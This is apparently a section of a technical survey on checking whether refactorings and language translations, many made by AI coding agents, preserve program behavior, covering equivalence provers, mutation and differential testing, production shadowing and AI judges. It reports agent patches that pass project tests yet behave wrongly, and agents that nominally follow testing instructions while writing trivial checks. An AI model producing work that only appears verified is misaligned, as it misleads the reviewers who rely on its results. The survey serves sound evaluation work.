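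Across five pairs of Red Hat kernel releases, DiffKemp classified 2,550 of 3,298 functions as equal and 675 as different, and returned no result for 73. Each comparison covered 85,000 to 150,000 lines of C and took 7 to 14 minutes. Malík and Vojnar spent a few hours per pair inspecting the reported differences by hand and found at most a handful of false alarms in each pair. Most of the differences were security or bug fixes.

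They also tested DiffKemp on nine successive versions of musl, an implementation of the C standard library, and on recent changes to the Linux kernel whose descriptions included the word "factor" or "refactor". They judged by hand whether each change altered behavior.

| Changes compared | Unchanged behavior, DiffKemp agreed | Unchanged behavior, false alarm | Changed behavior, DiffKemp caught it | Changed behavior, missed |
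|---|---|---|---|---|
| musl, 1,500 edited passages | 860 | 29 | 611 | 0 |
| Linux refactorings, 42 functions | 10 | 10 | 22 | 0 |

In the kernel sample, 22 of the 42 functions in supposed refactorings changed behavior, for instance because the developer had added a safety check, so the label on a change is poor evidence of what it does. DiffKemp caught all 22, but it could confirm equivalence for only half of the functions whose behavior was unchanged. Most edits between musl versions were evidently simpler than these kernel changes.

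Heavier tools should in principle be able to confirm the rest. Around 2020, Malík and Vojnar tried one, LLRêve, on 30 functions, and it completed only one comparison. It crashed on many of the others because it did not support common features of kernel code. The remaining runs exceeded a 30-second limit, though a longer limit might have helped.

*Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* examines a much larger change, in which a company used automated rules to make machine-generated COBOL readable. The rules cut the code, which spanned 3,014 files, from about eight million lines to about five million. The comparison tool reduces each version of a file to a graph of its branches, jumps and database calls, then checks whether every path through one graph has a matching path in the other. It showed that 139 files (4.6%) were equivalent in this sense.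 The number rose to 902 (29.9%) when the tool could skip up to 20 unmatched steps, but a person then has to check every skipped step.

Even a complete match between the graphs falls well short of proving that behavior is the same, because the tool ignores ordinary statements and would miss a changed price formula. Ignoring them was reasonable in this project because only 17 of the company's 140 rules touched individual statements. It would be unsafe with a coding agent, which follows no such fixed list of rules. The graphs are still useful for deciding where to test first.

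### Verified translation from C to Rust

Translation into another language removes most of the similarity that DiffKemp depends on. C-to-Rust translation is the most active area because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that make C programs insecure. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes two common checks for translations by language models. One compares the translation with a second Rust program that tools derive mechanically from the C code. The other runs both versions on random inputs, which the paper calls a weak form of equivalence checking. In 2026, two projects replaced these checks with proofs for most of the programs they tried.

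Heimdall, a system by Dasu and colleagues, translates eBPF programs from C to Rust. These programs are small extensions to the Linux kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic. They are good candidates for proof because the kernel accepts only programs that it can confirm will finish, and because the C and Rust versions compile to the same low-level instructions. An AI agent writes the Rust version, and the system compares it with the C version using symbolic execution and the SMT solver Z3. If the two differ, the agent receives a counterexample and can try again.

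Heimdall verified 109 of 115 programs for about $3 each on average. It verified parts of three others, and the last three were too large for symbolic execution. On a subset of 51 programs, four agents without Heimdall always produced code that compiled, but only 6 to 11 of each agent's translations were equivalent to the original. With Heimdall, the best of these agents produced 50 equivalent translations. Just over a quarter of the equivalence failures in the whole experiment occurred because the translation kept data in a different kind of storage than the C program did. Some of these failures may be harmless if no other software reads the data there.

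In Heimdall, a "verified" result assumes that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that uninitialized memory contains zeros. Dasu and colleagues chose these assumptions so that a Rust version can pass the check even if it handles errors more carefully than the C version. The proofs therefore don't cover what happens when a helper function fails.

Kim and colleagues remove the limit on loops. Their tool, R2C2, uses the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a formal proof. R2C2 compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate language and generates a theorem stating that the Rust program refines the C program. Previously proved results cover most of the argument, and an AI agent writes the part specific to each translation. If the agent makes a mistake, Rocq rejects the proof. R2C2 also checks that the agent has not added assumptions or left gaps.

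R2C2 checked language-model translations of 519 C programs into Rust. The C programs averaged 13 lines. It proved 486 translations correct, reported counterexamples for 26, and failed on 7 that used features it doesn't support. VERT validated only 158 of the same translations and reported counterexamples for 120 that R2C2 had proved correct. All 120 were false alarms, more than half of them because VERT had given functions invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. Only 3 of R2C2's 26 counterexamples were genuine. One was the very long string. In the other two, the C program returns a null pointer when the computer runs out of memory, while the Rust program crashes.

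Validation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, but one function with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Kim and colleagues also validated QOI, an image-compression library with 312 lines of C, in two proofs that took 12.6 and 7 hours. Proofs of separate functions can run in parallel, so these times don't rule out larger projects. Still, nobody has shown that the method works on anything close to the 800,000 lines of GitHub's Copilot migration.

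### Agents that write proofs

R2C2 depends on a skill that AI models acquired recently. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested whether language models could write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the programmer supplies conditions and invariants, and an SMT solver fills in most of the reasoning. Lean is a proof assistant like Rocq and leaves more of the proof to the user. The tasks also differed between the languages, so the percentages don't measure the difficulty of the languages alone. On an older set of Dafny tasks that asked only for proofs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

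Progress in Lean has been just as fast. On *VERINA*, a set of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 wrote correct code 72.6% of the time but proved it correct only 4.9% of the time. On another set, CLEVER, early models fully solved 1 of 161 problems. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result in which the coding agent Claude Code solved nearly all of them.

A proof establishes only that a program meets its stated specification, and the specification may leave out what matters. Suppose an agent proves that a shop's half-price function never returns more than the original price. The same theorem would hold for a function that returned a price of zero for every item.

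VeriBench measures this problem by giving an agent a Python program, with its description and tests, and asking for a Lean version, theorems about its behavior and proofs of those theorems. All the files that Codex and Claude Code produced passed Lean's type checker, but neither agent scored above 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its theorems matched those that human experts had approved. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorem is at least as hard for agents as proving it.

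The exact scores call for some caution because a language model judged whether theorems matched. When the researchers checked a different AI judge against human ratings, the agreement was only moderate. An agent's theorem can also be useful without matching the expert's. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, 2026) scores generated specifications with a formal check, so it doesn't need expert theorems. It also found that generating verifiable code remained very hard for leading models.

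### Using the old program as the specification

R2C2 uses the old program as its specification, so the theorem it must prove is always that the new program does only what the old one could do. The agent can't replace this theorem with an easier one. This removes the main weakness that VeriBench found and explains how R2C2 could prove 94% of its translations correct in the same year that agents did badly at choosing theorems.

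The approach works less well when the old program is wrong. While translating real eBPF programs, Heimdall exposed nine bugs in the C versions, and the developers have since fixed eight. In Katran, which Meta uses to distribute network traffic among its servers, a programmer had written `=` (assign a value) instead of `==` (compare two values). Two other programs leaked kernel memory addresses, which help attackers.

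Heimdall's final result may have a formal proof, but choosing which behavior to prove still requires judgment. When Heimdall finds a difference between the C program and its Rust translation, the solver can't determine whether the translation introduced a bug or fixed one, so a language model decides. If the model attributes the difference to a mistake in the translation, the agent has to change the Rust code, which could restore the old bug if the model is wrong. If it attributes the difference to a bug in the C program, the process stops and a developer reviews the claim.

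The old program also needs a precise meaning. VeriBench's agents write a Lean version of a Python program, but the benchmark includes no complete formal definition of Python. A proof about the Lean version applies to the Python program only if the translation is faithful, and Lean can't check that. R2C2 avoids this problem by compiling the actual C code.

Even then, people and agents make choices that become part of the theorem. Kim and colleagues set the permitted inputs for each of the 519 programs by hand, and an AI agent decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument. If a translation swapped two arguments of the same type, such as a price and a quantity, and the agent paired them in the swapped order, the proof could succeed even though callers that kept the old order would get wrong results. Reviewers therefore still have to read the theorem, even if they skip the proof.

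### Limits and trusted parts

These methods deal mainly with programs that do one thing at a time. DiffKemp checks that both versions use locks in the same way, then compares them as if nothing else were running. Heimdall compares the number of atomic instructions in the two versions, which are operations that other parts of the system can't interrupt. Dasu and colleagues call this a coarse check, since an agent could remove the protection in one place and add it in another without changing the total. If an agent replaced one lock with several smaller ones to improve speed, none of these tools could prove the change safe.

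Data connected by pointers also makes equivalence difficult to prove. Two pointers can lead to the same object, so a change made through one affects what is read through the other. The two versions may also arrange the same data differently in memory. R2C2 handles these different arrangements by relating each one to a shared abstract value. For example, a C array and a Rust `Vec` can represent the same list. The researchers defined these relations for five kinds of data, but not for recursive structures such as linked lists and trees, which caused four of the tool's seven failures.

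Programs also call libraries, whose code is usually too large to include in the proof. Heimdall instead uses simplified models of 56 kernel functions, and R2C2 uses models of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions. If a model is wrong, a valid proof can support a false conclusion. R2C2 also requires both versions to perform the same sequence of file operations, so it can't prove that a translation is equivalent if it reads a file in one step and the original read it in several. The export program that replaced 1,000 price requests with one would fail a similar check, even if the team cared only about the finished file.

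Differences between languages cause false alarms too. C doesn't define the result when a sum of signed integers is too large for its type, so any Rust result would be acceptable. But if the C compiler has already made the sum wrap around, R2C2 reports a mismatch unless the Rust program does the same. This accounted for 20 of its 23 false alarms. The other three came from C code that read past the end of a row in a table, which C also leaves undefined.

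A proof is therefore only as reliable as the software that checks it and the formal model of the language. Heimdall's users must trust Z3 and the whole symbolic execution system. R2C2's users must trust Rocq's small proof checker, a formal definition of LLVM's intermediate language, the program that reads code into it, the library models and the compilers. To test their system, Dasu and colleagues ran ten verified translations alongside the C originals 100 times each, using the same file operations, signals and network connections. The recorded events matched in all 1,000 runs after the researchers excluded values that change every time, such as timestamps.

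## Testing whether two versions behave alike

Most large changes include code that no current tool can prove equivalent to the original, so teams have to run the software and check its behavior. They can run their existing tests, or run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Coverage

Running a project's existing tests on the new version takes almost no effort, but how strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how much of the behavior the tests check. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) uses two common measures, line coverage and branch coverage. Line coverage is the share of lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of branches that run, where an `if` statement has one branch for true and one for false.

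Suppose the shop halves prices of 100 cents or more and leaves cheaper items alone:

```
def sale_price(p):          # price in cents
    if p >= 100:
        return round(p / 2)
    return p

assert sale_price(200) == 100
assert sale_price(50) == 50
```

The two tests run every line and both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. If an agent changed `>=` to `>`, items at exactly 100 cents would go back to full price, but both tests would still pass and coverage would stay at 100%. Coverage would also be unchanged if someone removed the expected values and left only the two calls, although the tests could then detect only a crash.

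*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a refactoring of Django, a Python web framework. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the code has to convert a numeric password first. Django's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it ran the changed line without testing the conversion. Twenty-five patches by AI agents left out the conversion and passed. Yu and colleagues call this a semantic blind spot. A coverage tool can't detect it because the test does run the affected code. The tool reports only coverage gaps, where the tests never reach that code.

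### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. A team can measure the score on the reference program before an agent starts work.

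Changing `>=` to `>` produces a standard mutant, and a test at 100 cents kills it. Another mutant replaces `round(p / 2)` with `p // 2`, which drops the fraction. The table compares this second mutant with the TypeScript translation that rounds halves up.

| Price | Python original | Mutant that drops the fraction | TypeScript translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 103 | 52 | 51 | 52 |

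A test at 103 cents detects the mutant but misses the translation's fault, and a test at 101 cents does the opposite. A test suite can therefore have a perfect mutation score and still miss the mistake an agent actually makes.

Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original code. If prices are whole numbers, for example, `p > 99` means the same as `p >= 100`. No algorithm can identify all such equivalent mutants, so people have to review the ones that survive. Many other mutants can be killed but aren't worth writing a test for. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), developers at Google initially judged 85% of reported mutants unproductive. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) explains that Google made the method usable by planting faults only in changed lines that tests already cover, and by showing a selection of the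 surviving mutants to the author and reviewers during code review. This works well for small changes, but a whole-codebase rewrite changes every line, so limiting faults to changed lines no longer reduces their number.

Large, well-kept test suites miss many mutants. Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, generated more than 15,000 mutants at Facebook, and over half survived. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, used a cruder fault, deleting everything a method does. In every project they studied, the tests ran some methods but did not fail when those methods were emptied.

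Agents now write many of the tests themselves. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, compared tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a software tool with human-written tests from Django and Pandas, a data library. When Leith undid the code change that had come with each test, 96.6% of Claude's tests correctly failed, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. In a separate trial with planted faults, Claude's whole suite detected 58.8% of the faults, and the tests for a similar-sized part of Django detected 58.3%. Leith points out that these percentages, called mutation scores, have no validated absolute scale and correlate only weakly with finding real faults among suites of equal size. They therefore don't show that the tests would detect 58% of regressions. The sample also left out tests written to show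 that old and new code are equivalent, which matter most for refactoring.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) set agents the harder task of writing a complete test suite for each of 165 applications from a detailed specification. They then ran each suite on mutants, which are versions of the application that each break a single requirement, with an average of 74 per application. Claude Opus 5 detected 55.5% of the mutants, GPT-6 Astra detected 50.1%, and the other four models stayed below 40%. About 95% of the two leading models' tests were correct, so their suites would have looked sound to a reviewer, but they often lacked the combinations of inputs needed to detect a mutant. For example, one specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored every path after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one path,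 so the mutant passed. The researchers derived the mutants from a reference suite that detects all of them by construction, so the scores compare agents with a very thorough suite, not with ordinary developers.

### Using the old program as the oracle

Characterization tests compare the new version's outputs with outputs saved from the old version. A team can generate thousands of these tests with little effort and can still run them after the old version is retired.

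The saved outputs need to come from running the old program, because a language model's prediction of them may be wrong. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, changed the behavior of small Java and Python programs, usually by editing one line, and asked eight models to write tests for the edited code. About a fifth of the tests failed. Over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, which the models had not been shown in that session. In those tests, the models had apparently based the expected outputs on what a familiar program usually does.

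Haroon and colleagues also made edits that did not change behavior, such as renaming a variable. New tests written for these versions covered 69% of branches, while the tests for the original programs covered 76%. The comparison slightly favors the originals, because the researchers kept only programs whose first set of tests all passed. The gap is still a reason to keep the old tests through a refactoring instead of having the agent write new ones afterwards.

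Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results directly, so it needs no saved outputs. Fuzzing can supply the inputs. A simple fuzzer generates random values, while a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and creates variations of it. Purely random data often fails a program's first validity check. Both versions then return the same error, and the comparison tests almost nothing. A useful generator therefore has to produce mostly valid inputs.

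Property-based testing also generates inputs, but it checks each output against a rule. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) suggests rules that suit many projects, for example that decoding an encoded value returns the original, or that sorting a list neither adds nor removes items. When an output breaks a rule, the tool looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, to give the developer a shorter example to study.

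A rule, like a proved theorem, may not cover the behavior that matters. Checking that a sale price never exceeds the full price can't reveal the one-cent difference between the Python and TypeScript versions. Osmani also lists equivalence as a property, meaning that an optimized function must return the same result as a simple, correct one. If the old program serves as the simple function, the property-based test becomes a differential test.

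A metamorphic test checks how outputs change when inputs change in a known way. It helps when nobody knows the right answer for any single input and the old program can't run. In the midpoint calculation, adding 2 to both positions should add 2 to the result. The faulty sum form satisfies this rule even when it overflows. For 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000 it returns −97,483,648, and adding 2 to both gives −97,483,646. Both results break the simpler rule that the midpoint must lie between `lo` and `hi`, so checking that rule on either pair reveals the fault.

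### Running the same test on both versions

A refactoring can make two versions hard to compare directly. If an agent renames a function, the old tests that call it no longer compile. The agent can update the tests, but then different tests check the two versions, and a mistake in the updated tests could hide a bug in the refactored code.

*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing one step away from the change. A language model writes a small Java class that reaches the changed code through public methods that exist in both versions. The model then writes tests for this class, and the tool runs identical tests on the old and new code. The paper gives an example of the kind of fault this is meant to catch. A method used to return an independent list, but a tidied version returned a fixed-size view of the program's internal data, so callers that added an item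 to the list would get an error.

Ayub and colleagues hand-labeled 183 refactoring commits from seven Java projects and tested SemaDiff on them. Every commit that SemaDiff reported as changing behavior did so, but it found only about 59% of the commits that changed behavior. A report of no difference is therefore much weaker evidence than a reported difference. The generated classes exposed about 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, while tests aimed at the projects' own calling code exposed about 15%. Often nothing in the project called the changed code, because it belonged to a library that other programs use. In one case the only caller ran in the middle of a session with a mail server, which is hard to set up in a test.

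After a migration to another language, the two versions no longer share even their public methods, so tests have to compare them through something outside the code, such as the command line, a network interface or the files the program writes.

### How many differences the existing tests miss

Dristi and Dwyer (February 2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often refactored code passes its tests but behaves differently from the original. They had six models simplify or speed up 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises, with instructions to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. The models produced 4,368 refactorings, of which 3,538 remained after the researchers removed those that failed to compile or exceeded a time limit. A fuzzer then ran each remaining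 refactoring and its original on 2,000 inputs for single functions or 1,000 for whole programs.

Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings gave a different output from the original code on at least one input. Of these 933 faulty refactorings, 202 passed all the tests that came with the exercise. Having more tests didn't help. The tests missed 22.4% of the faulty refactorings in exercises that averaged 21 tests, and 21.7% in exercises that averaged 3. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the additional tests follow the same paths through the code.

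The models in this study are old. The best known is GPT-4o, and the others have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Current agents probably break such small programs far less often, so the range of 19% to 35% is a poor estimate for them. The share of mistakes that tests miss depends partly on the tests, but it could rise or fall with better models. They may avoid the obvious mistakes and leave a higher proportion of subtle ones. The time limit may also have excluded rewrites that never finish, which would be serious regressions.

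For whole repositories, the best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. An agent's patch counts as correct if it passes the tests connected with the developers' fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. Because a bug fix is meant to change behavior, they compared each patch with the developers' fix instead of the old program. They used a language model to write tests intended to pass on one of these two versions and fail on the other.

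These tests revealed a difference in 260 patches, or 29.6%. Running each project's entire test suite had identified 68 faulty patches but had not flagged 215 of the 260. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so the library then accepted coordinates that were imaginary.

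Many of the differences were hard to judge. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and found 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which later audited the study, emphasizes these counts. A test may use an input for which nobody specified the right result, or detect something that the human fix changed by accident. A pure refactoring is easier to judge because the old program supplies the expected result for every input.

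More recent agents show a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. Language models wrote these tests, so some rejections may be unfair, although the researchers tried to remove tests that were too closely tied to the human solution. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) had agents write differential tests for whole-codebase migrations. These tests exposed differences in 60 of 88 migrations that had passed every fixed check.

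### What a clean run shows

Suppose that two versions differ on a fraction p of all inputs, and that a team tests n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance that every result matches is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 2,000 inputs without a difference, the bound is 0.15%. If a service handles ten million calls a day, the bound still allows for 15,000 differing calls. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one call a day, the team would need 30 million inputs without a difference.

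The bound holds only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real use. The two midpoint formulas show how much this matters. In the table, `lo` is never larger than `hi`.

| Range of positions | Pairs tested | Chance of finding a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 0 to 2^31 − 1 | 1 | About 50% |
| 0 to 2^31 − 1 | 10 | About 99.9% |

After testing 2,000 small pairs without finding a difference, a team could correctly report that the formulas differ on at most 0.15% of small pairs. This test is right for a program that will only ever search short lists, but useless if someone later gives the program an array of two billion items.

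Fuzzers deliberately favor inputs that are unusual in real use, and they build new inputs from old ones, so the inputs are neither representative nor independent. This often exposes faults much sooner than ordinary inputs would, but you can't estimate how often users will see failures from a million fuzzed inputs that reveal none. Both fuzzing and tests with ordinary inputs could miss a difference that appears only for one rare input, such as a single customer number. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends describing a pass as evidence about the tested behavior, not as proof of equivalence.

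### Copied production traffic

A team can test with real inputs by running the new version beside the old one and copying each live request to both. Users receive only the old version's reply, so, unlike in a staged release, the new version's mistakes don't reach them. A separate program compares the two replies and records any differences.

At ten million calls a day, three days of traffic provide the 30 million inputs needed to bound the differences at one call a day. That figure is optimistic because customers repeat similar requests, so the inputs are not fully independent. Three days in March also include no end-of-year accounts or holiday sales. Teams can add characterization tests for these, using inputs saved from earlier years.

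The main danger is that the new version might act on the copied requests. If both versions process an order, the customer pays twice. The team can give the new version its own copy of the database and replace outside services, such as the card processor, with stand-ins that return the replies the old version received. But the stand-ins have no reply to return when the new version makes different calls. For example, the rewritten export program from earlier fetches 1,000 prices in one request, which matches no recorded reply.

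### Side effects, randomness and time

Every comparison method has to deal with programs that change stored data, use random numbers or read the clock. Without some control over these, identical programs appear to differ.

| Method | Side effects | Randomness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization tests | Start from a saved state and compare the final files and data | Fix the random values used in the recording | Set the clock to the time of the recording |
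| Differential testing and fuzzing | Give each version a fresh copy of the same starting state | Supply the same random values to both versions | Use one simulated clock for both |
| Property-based and metamorphic tests | Reset the state between inputs and write rules about the final state | Choose rules that hold for any random value | Generate the time like any other input |
| Copied production traffic | Use a separate database and stand-ins for outside services | Run two copies of the old version to see which fields vary by themselves | Pass on the time the old version used, or ignore timestamps |

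Programmers usually control randomness by setting a seed, a starting number from which the program calculates all its "random" values. This works only if both versions use the same generator and request values in the same order. Python and Rust programs given the same seed will normally produce different values, and so will a refactored program that draws two values in reverse order. A safer method is to record the values and supply each one where the program needs it. If that is impractical, the team can compare the two versions' distributions of results over many runs.

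Ignoring a field that varies is easier but can hide faults. If the comparison skips all timestamps, it will miss a migration that writes them in the wrong time zone. A narrower rule, such as requiring the two timestamps to be within five seconds of each other, would catch that mistake.

### Telling agents which technique to use

These techniques are well known, and agents can describe all of them. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu tested whether telling an agent to use one helps. Luu had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstd data-compression format in Rust, and added instructions such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4" to the prompt. There were 26 versions of the prompt, including one with no extra instruction, and four longer sets of testing advice. Luu ran each of them 80 times at each of two effort levels and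 counted how many runs passed every hidden test.

No instruction did much better than the others, and the prompt without any did well above average. Luu found that most agents had barely used the technique they were told to use. Some wrote their usual tests inside the named framework. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved properties that had little to do with the likely bugs. Those told to use property-based testing relied on completely random inputs, which the program rejected immediately, or checked trivial rules. Luu found much the same with IMAP, an email protocol, in 40 runs of each prompt.

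Agents often chose test inputs that could not reveal bugs. Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, which can't show whether the program has mixed them up. Another part of the format requires reading bits in reverse order, and some agents tested this with data that is the same in both directions. Agents were told to use fuzzing in 160 runs, but they generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10, and about half of those 10 runs found real bugs. A short set of instructions by Luu scored highest. It asked agents to list likely mistakes and choose inputs on which a mistake would change the result. Agents only partly followed these instructions, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the score.

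In Luu's experiment, agents wrote new code, so the results are limited evidence about changes to existing code. Agents told to use differential testing had no old program to compare against. None wrote two complete implementations, and when they wrote a piece twice, they tended to repeat the same bug. In a migration, the old program is already an independent second version.

A reference program doesn't solve the problem of choosing inputs. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment and let the agents run the original application on any input to see the correct output, but the agents' mutation scores did not improve.

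## Asking AI models to judge whether a change preserves behavior

A team can't always run both versions of a program. The old one may need a license that has expired, a discontinued operating system or a live payment network. Other projects have few tests, or receive changes too large for people to read. In these cases a team can give both versions to an AI model and ask whether they behave the same.

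A model can catch faults that tests miss. For example, it may flag that Python and TypeScript round halves differently, even if no test tries a 45-cent price. But the model's answer is a prediction made without a proof or a run of the code, so its value depends on how often such predictions are right.

The accuracy of a model's judgment may also depend on which model makes it and what else that model has read. In self-review, the model that wrote the change assesses it in the same session, with its earlier plans and explanations still in its context (the text it works from). A team can instead start a second copy of the same model with only the code and the question in its context, or use a different model, perhaps from another company. Both alternatives cost more than self-review because the reviewer has to read the code again.

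### Making the judge trace the code

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tests whether a model judges better when it has to fill in a fixed template, a method the paper calls semi-formal reasoning. The model receives two patches for the same bug and predicts whether they would give the same results on the project's tests. It can search and read the whole repository, including the tests, but it can't run the project's code.

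One pair of patches changes how Django prints years before 1000 as two digits. One patch uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, both seem to give "76", and without the template the model declared them equivalent. With the template, the model has to work through these steps:

1. It states its premises, namely what each patch changes and what behavior the tests check.
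2. For each test, it traces the code under each patch and predicts a pass or a failure. In this case it looked up `format` and found that Django defines its own function of that name in the same file. Django's function expects a date, so the patch that passes it a plain number crashes.
3. It compares the predicted results test by test. If any differ, it has to name the test and the code responsible.
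4. It derives the verdict from those comparisons and the definition of equivalence stated at the top of the template.

Ugare and Chandra tried the template on two sets of patches. The first has 170 pairs curated to be difficult, and in many of them the two patches look alike but only one passes the tests. The second pairs 200 randomly chosen patches written by an agent, half of them correct, with the developers' own fixes.

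| Patches | Judge | Accuracy without template | Accuracy with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 curated pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 agent patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 200 agent patches | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |

On the curated pairs, the template raised Opus's average number of steps from 10 to 28. The extra reading seems to help only if something directs it. On the agent patches, Opus scored 87.5% when it saw only the changed files and answered immediately, and 87.0% when it could explore the repository without a template. A simple measure of text similarity between the two patches scored 73%.

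Rocq checks every step of R2C2's proofs, but no software checks the completed template, so a model can fill in every field and still be wrong. In the remaining errors, Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed an outside library's behavior from a function's name. In other cases it found a real difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. In a separate trial on questions about code, it traced five functions in detail but missed that later code already handled the problem it had found, and gave a confident wrong answer.

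The model also judges equivalence only on the project's tests, so even a perfect judge would call two patches equivalent if they differed only on an untested input, such as a numeric password in Django.

### What a verdict of "same" is worth

Most changes that reach a judge probably preserve behavior, but almost half of the curated pairs were not equivalent, so the accuracy figures don't directly show how far to trust a verdict. That requires counting missed differences and false alarms separately. The percentages that Ugare and Chandra report imply that 100 of the curated pairs had the same test results and 70 had different ones. With the template, Opus missed 12 of the 70 differences and raised 7 false alarms on the other 100 pairs. Without it, Opus missed 15 differences and raised 22 false alarms.

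Suppose a judge with the template's error rates reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. It returns a "same" verdict for about 9 of the faulty changes (12/70) and about 883 of the 950 sound ones (93%). About 9 of its 892 "same" verdicts are therefore wrong, so a "same" verdict lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 5% to about 1%. The judge flags the other 108 or so changes as different, but only about 41 of those are faulty.

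| Share of changes that are faulty | Chance that a "same" verdict is wrong | Chance that a "different" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 38% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 75% |

Without the template, the judge would miss 11 of the 50 faulty changes instead of 9, and it would flag 248 changes instead of 108. In this example, the template helps mostly by greatly reducing the number of false alarms people have to investigate.

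A low error rate per verdict can still leave several faults in a large migration. If 20 of 2,000 translated functions are faulty, only 0.2% of the "same" verdicts are wrong, but three or four broken functions still go undetected. The estimate is rough because the sample had only 70 differing pairs, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%. Ordinary changes may be easier to judge than these curated ones, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.5. But the pairs were bug fixes in Python, and whole-file translations could well be harder.

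### Benchmarks of equivalence judgments

*EquiBench* is the best-known test of whether models can recognize equivalent programs. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, and half the pairs in each category are labeled equivalent. One category covers the removal of code from C programs, which preserves behavior only if that code never has any effect. Another covers rearranged calculations for graphics processors, and a third covers short assembly programs rewritten to run faster. The other three contain pairs of Python solutions to programming-contest problems, with different algorithms, different variable names or both.

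The scores are now mostly of historical interest. An early version of *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% overall and 59.0% on GPU programs. Random guessing would score 50%. The published version (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, and the best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%.

On the graphics-processor programs, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the pairs that differed but only 27.5% of the pairs that were equivalent, so it usually treated a large restructuring as a change in behavior. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted one synchronization instruction from one program, which allowed parts of that program to read data before other parts had finished writing it. The model still called the two programs equivalent until the researchers hinted that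 synchronization was missing. Wei and colleagues conclude that models often rely on how similar the text looks instead of working out what the programs do. This would be a serious problem when checking an agent's work, because a correct translation can look completely different from the original, while a harmful mistake may affect only one line.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness directly with a newer benchmark, CETBench, which applies a random series of predefined edits to pairs of programs that solve the same task or different tasks. Even simple edits made leading models much less accurate, and comparing programs in different languages was harder still. Further training on such pairs improved the results, so at least part of the weakness comes from how models are trained.

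### Letting the judge answer "unclear"

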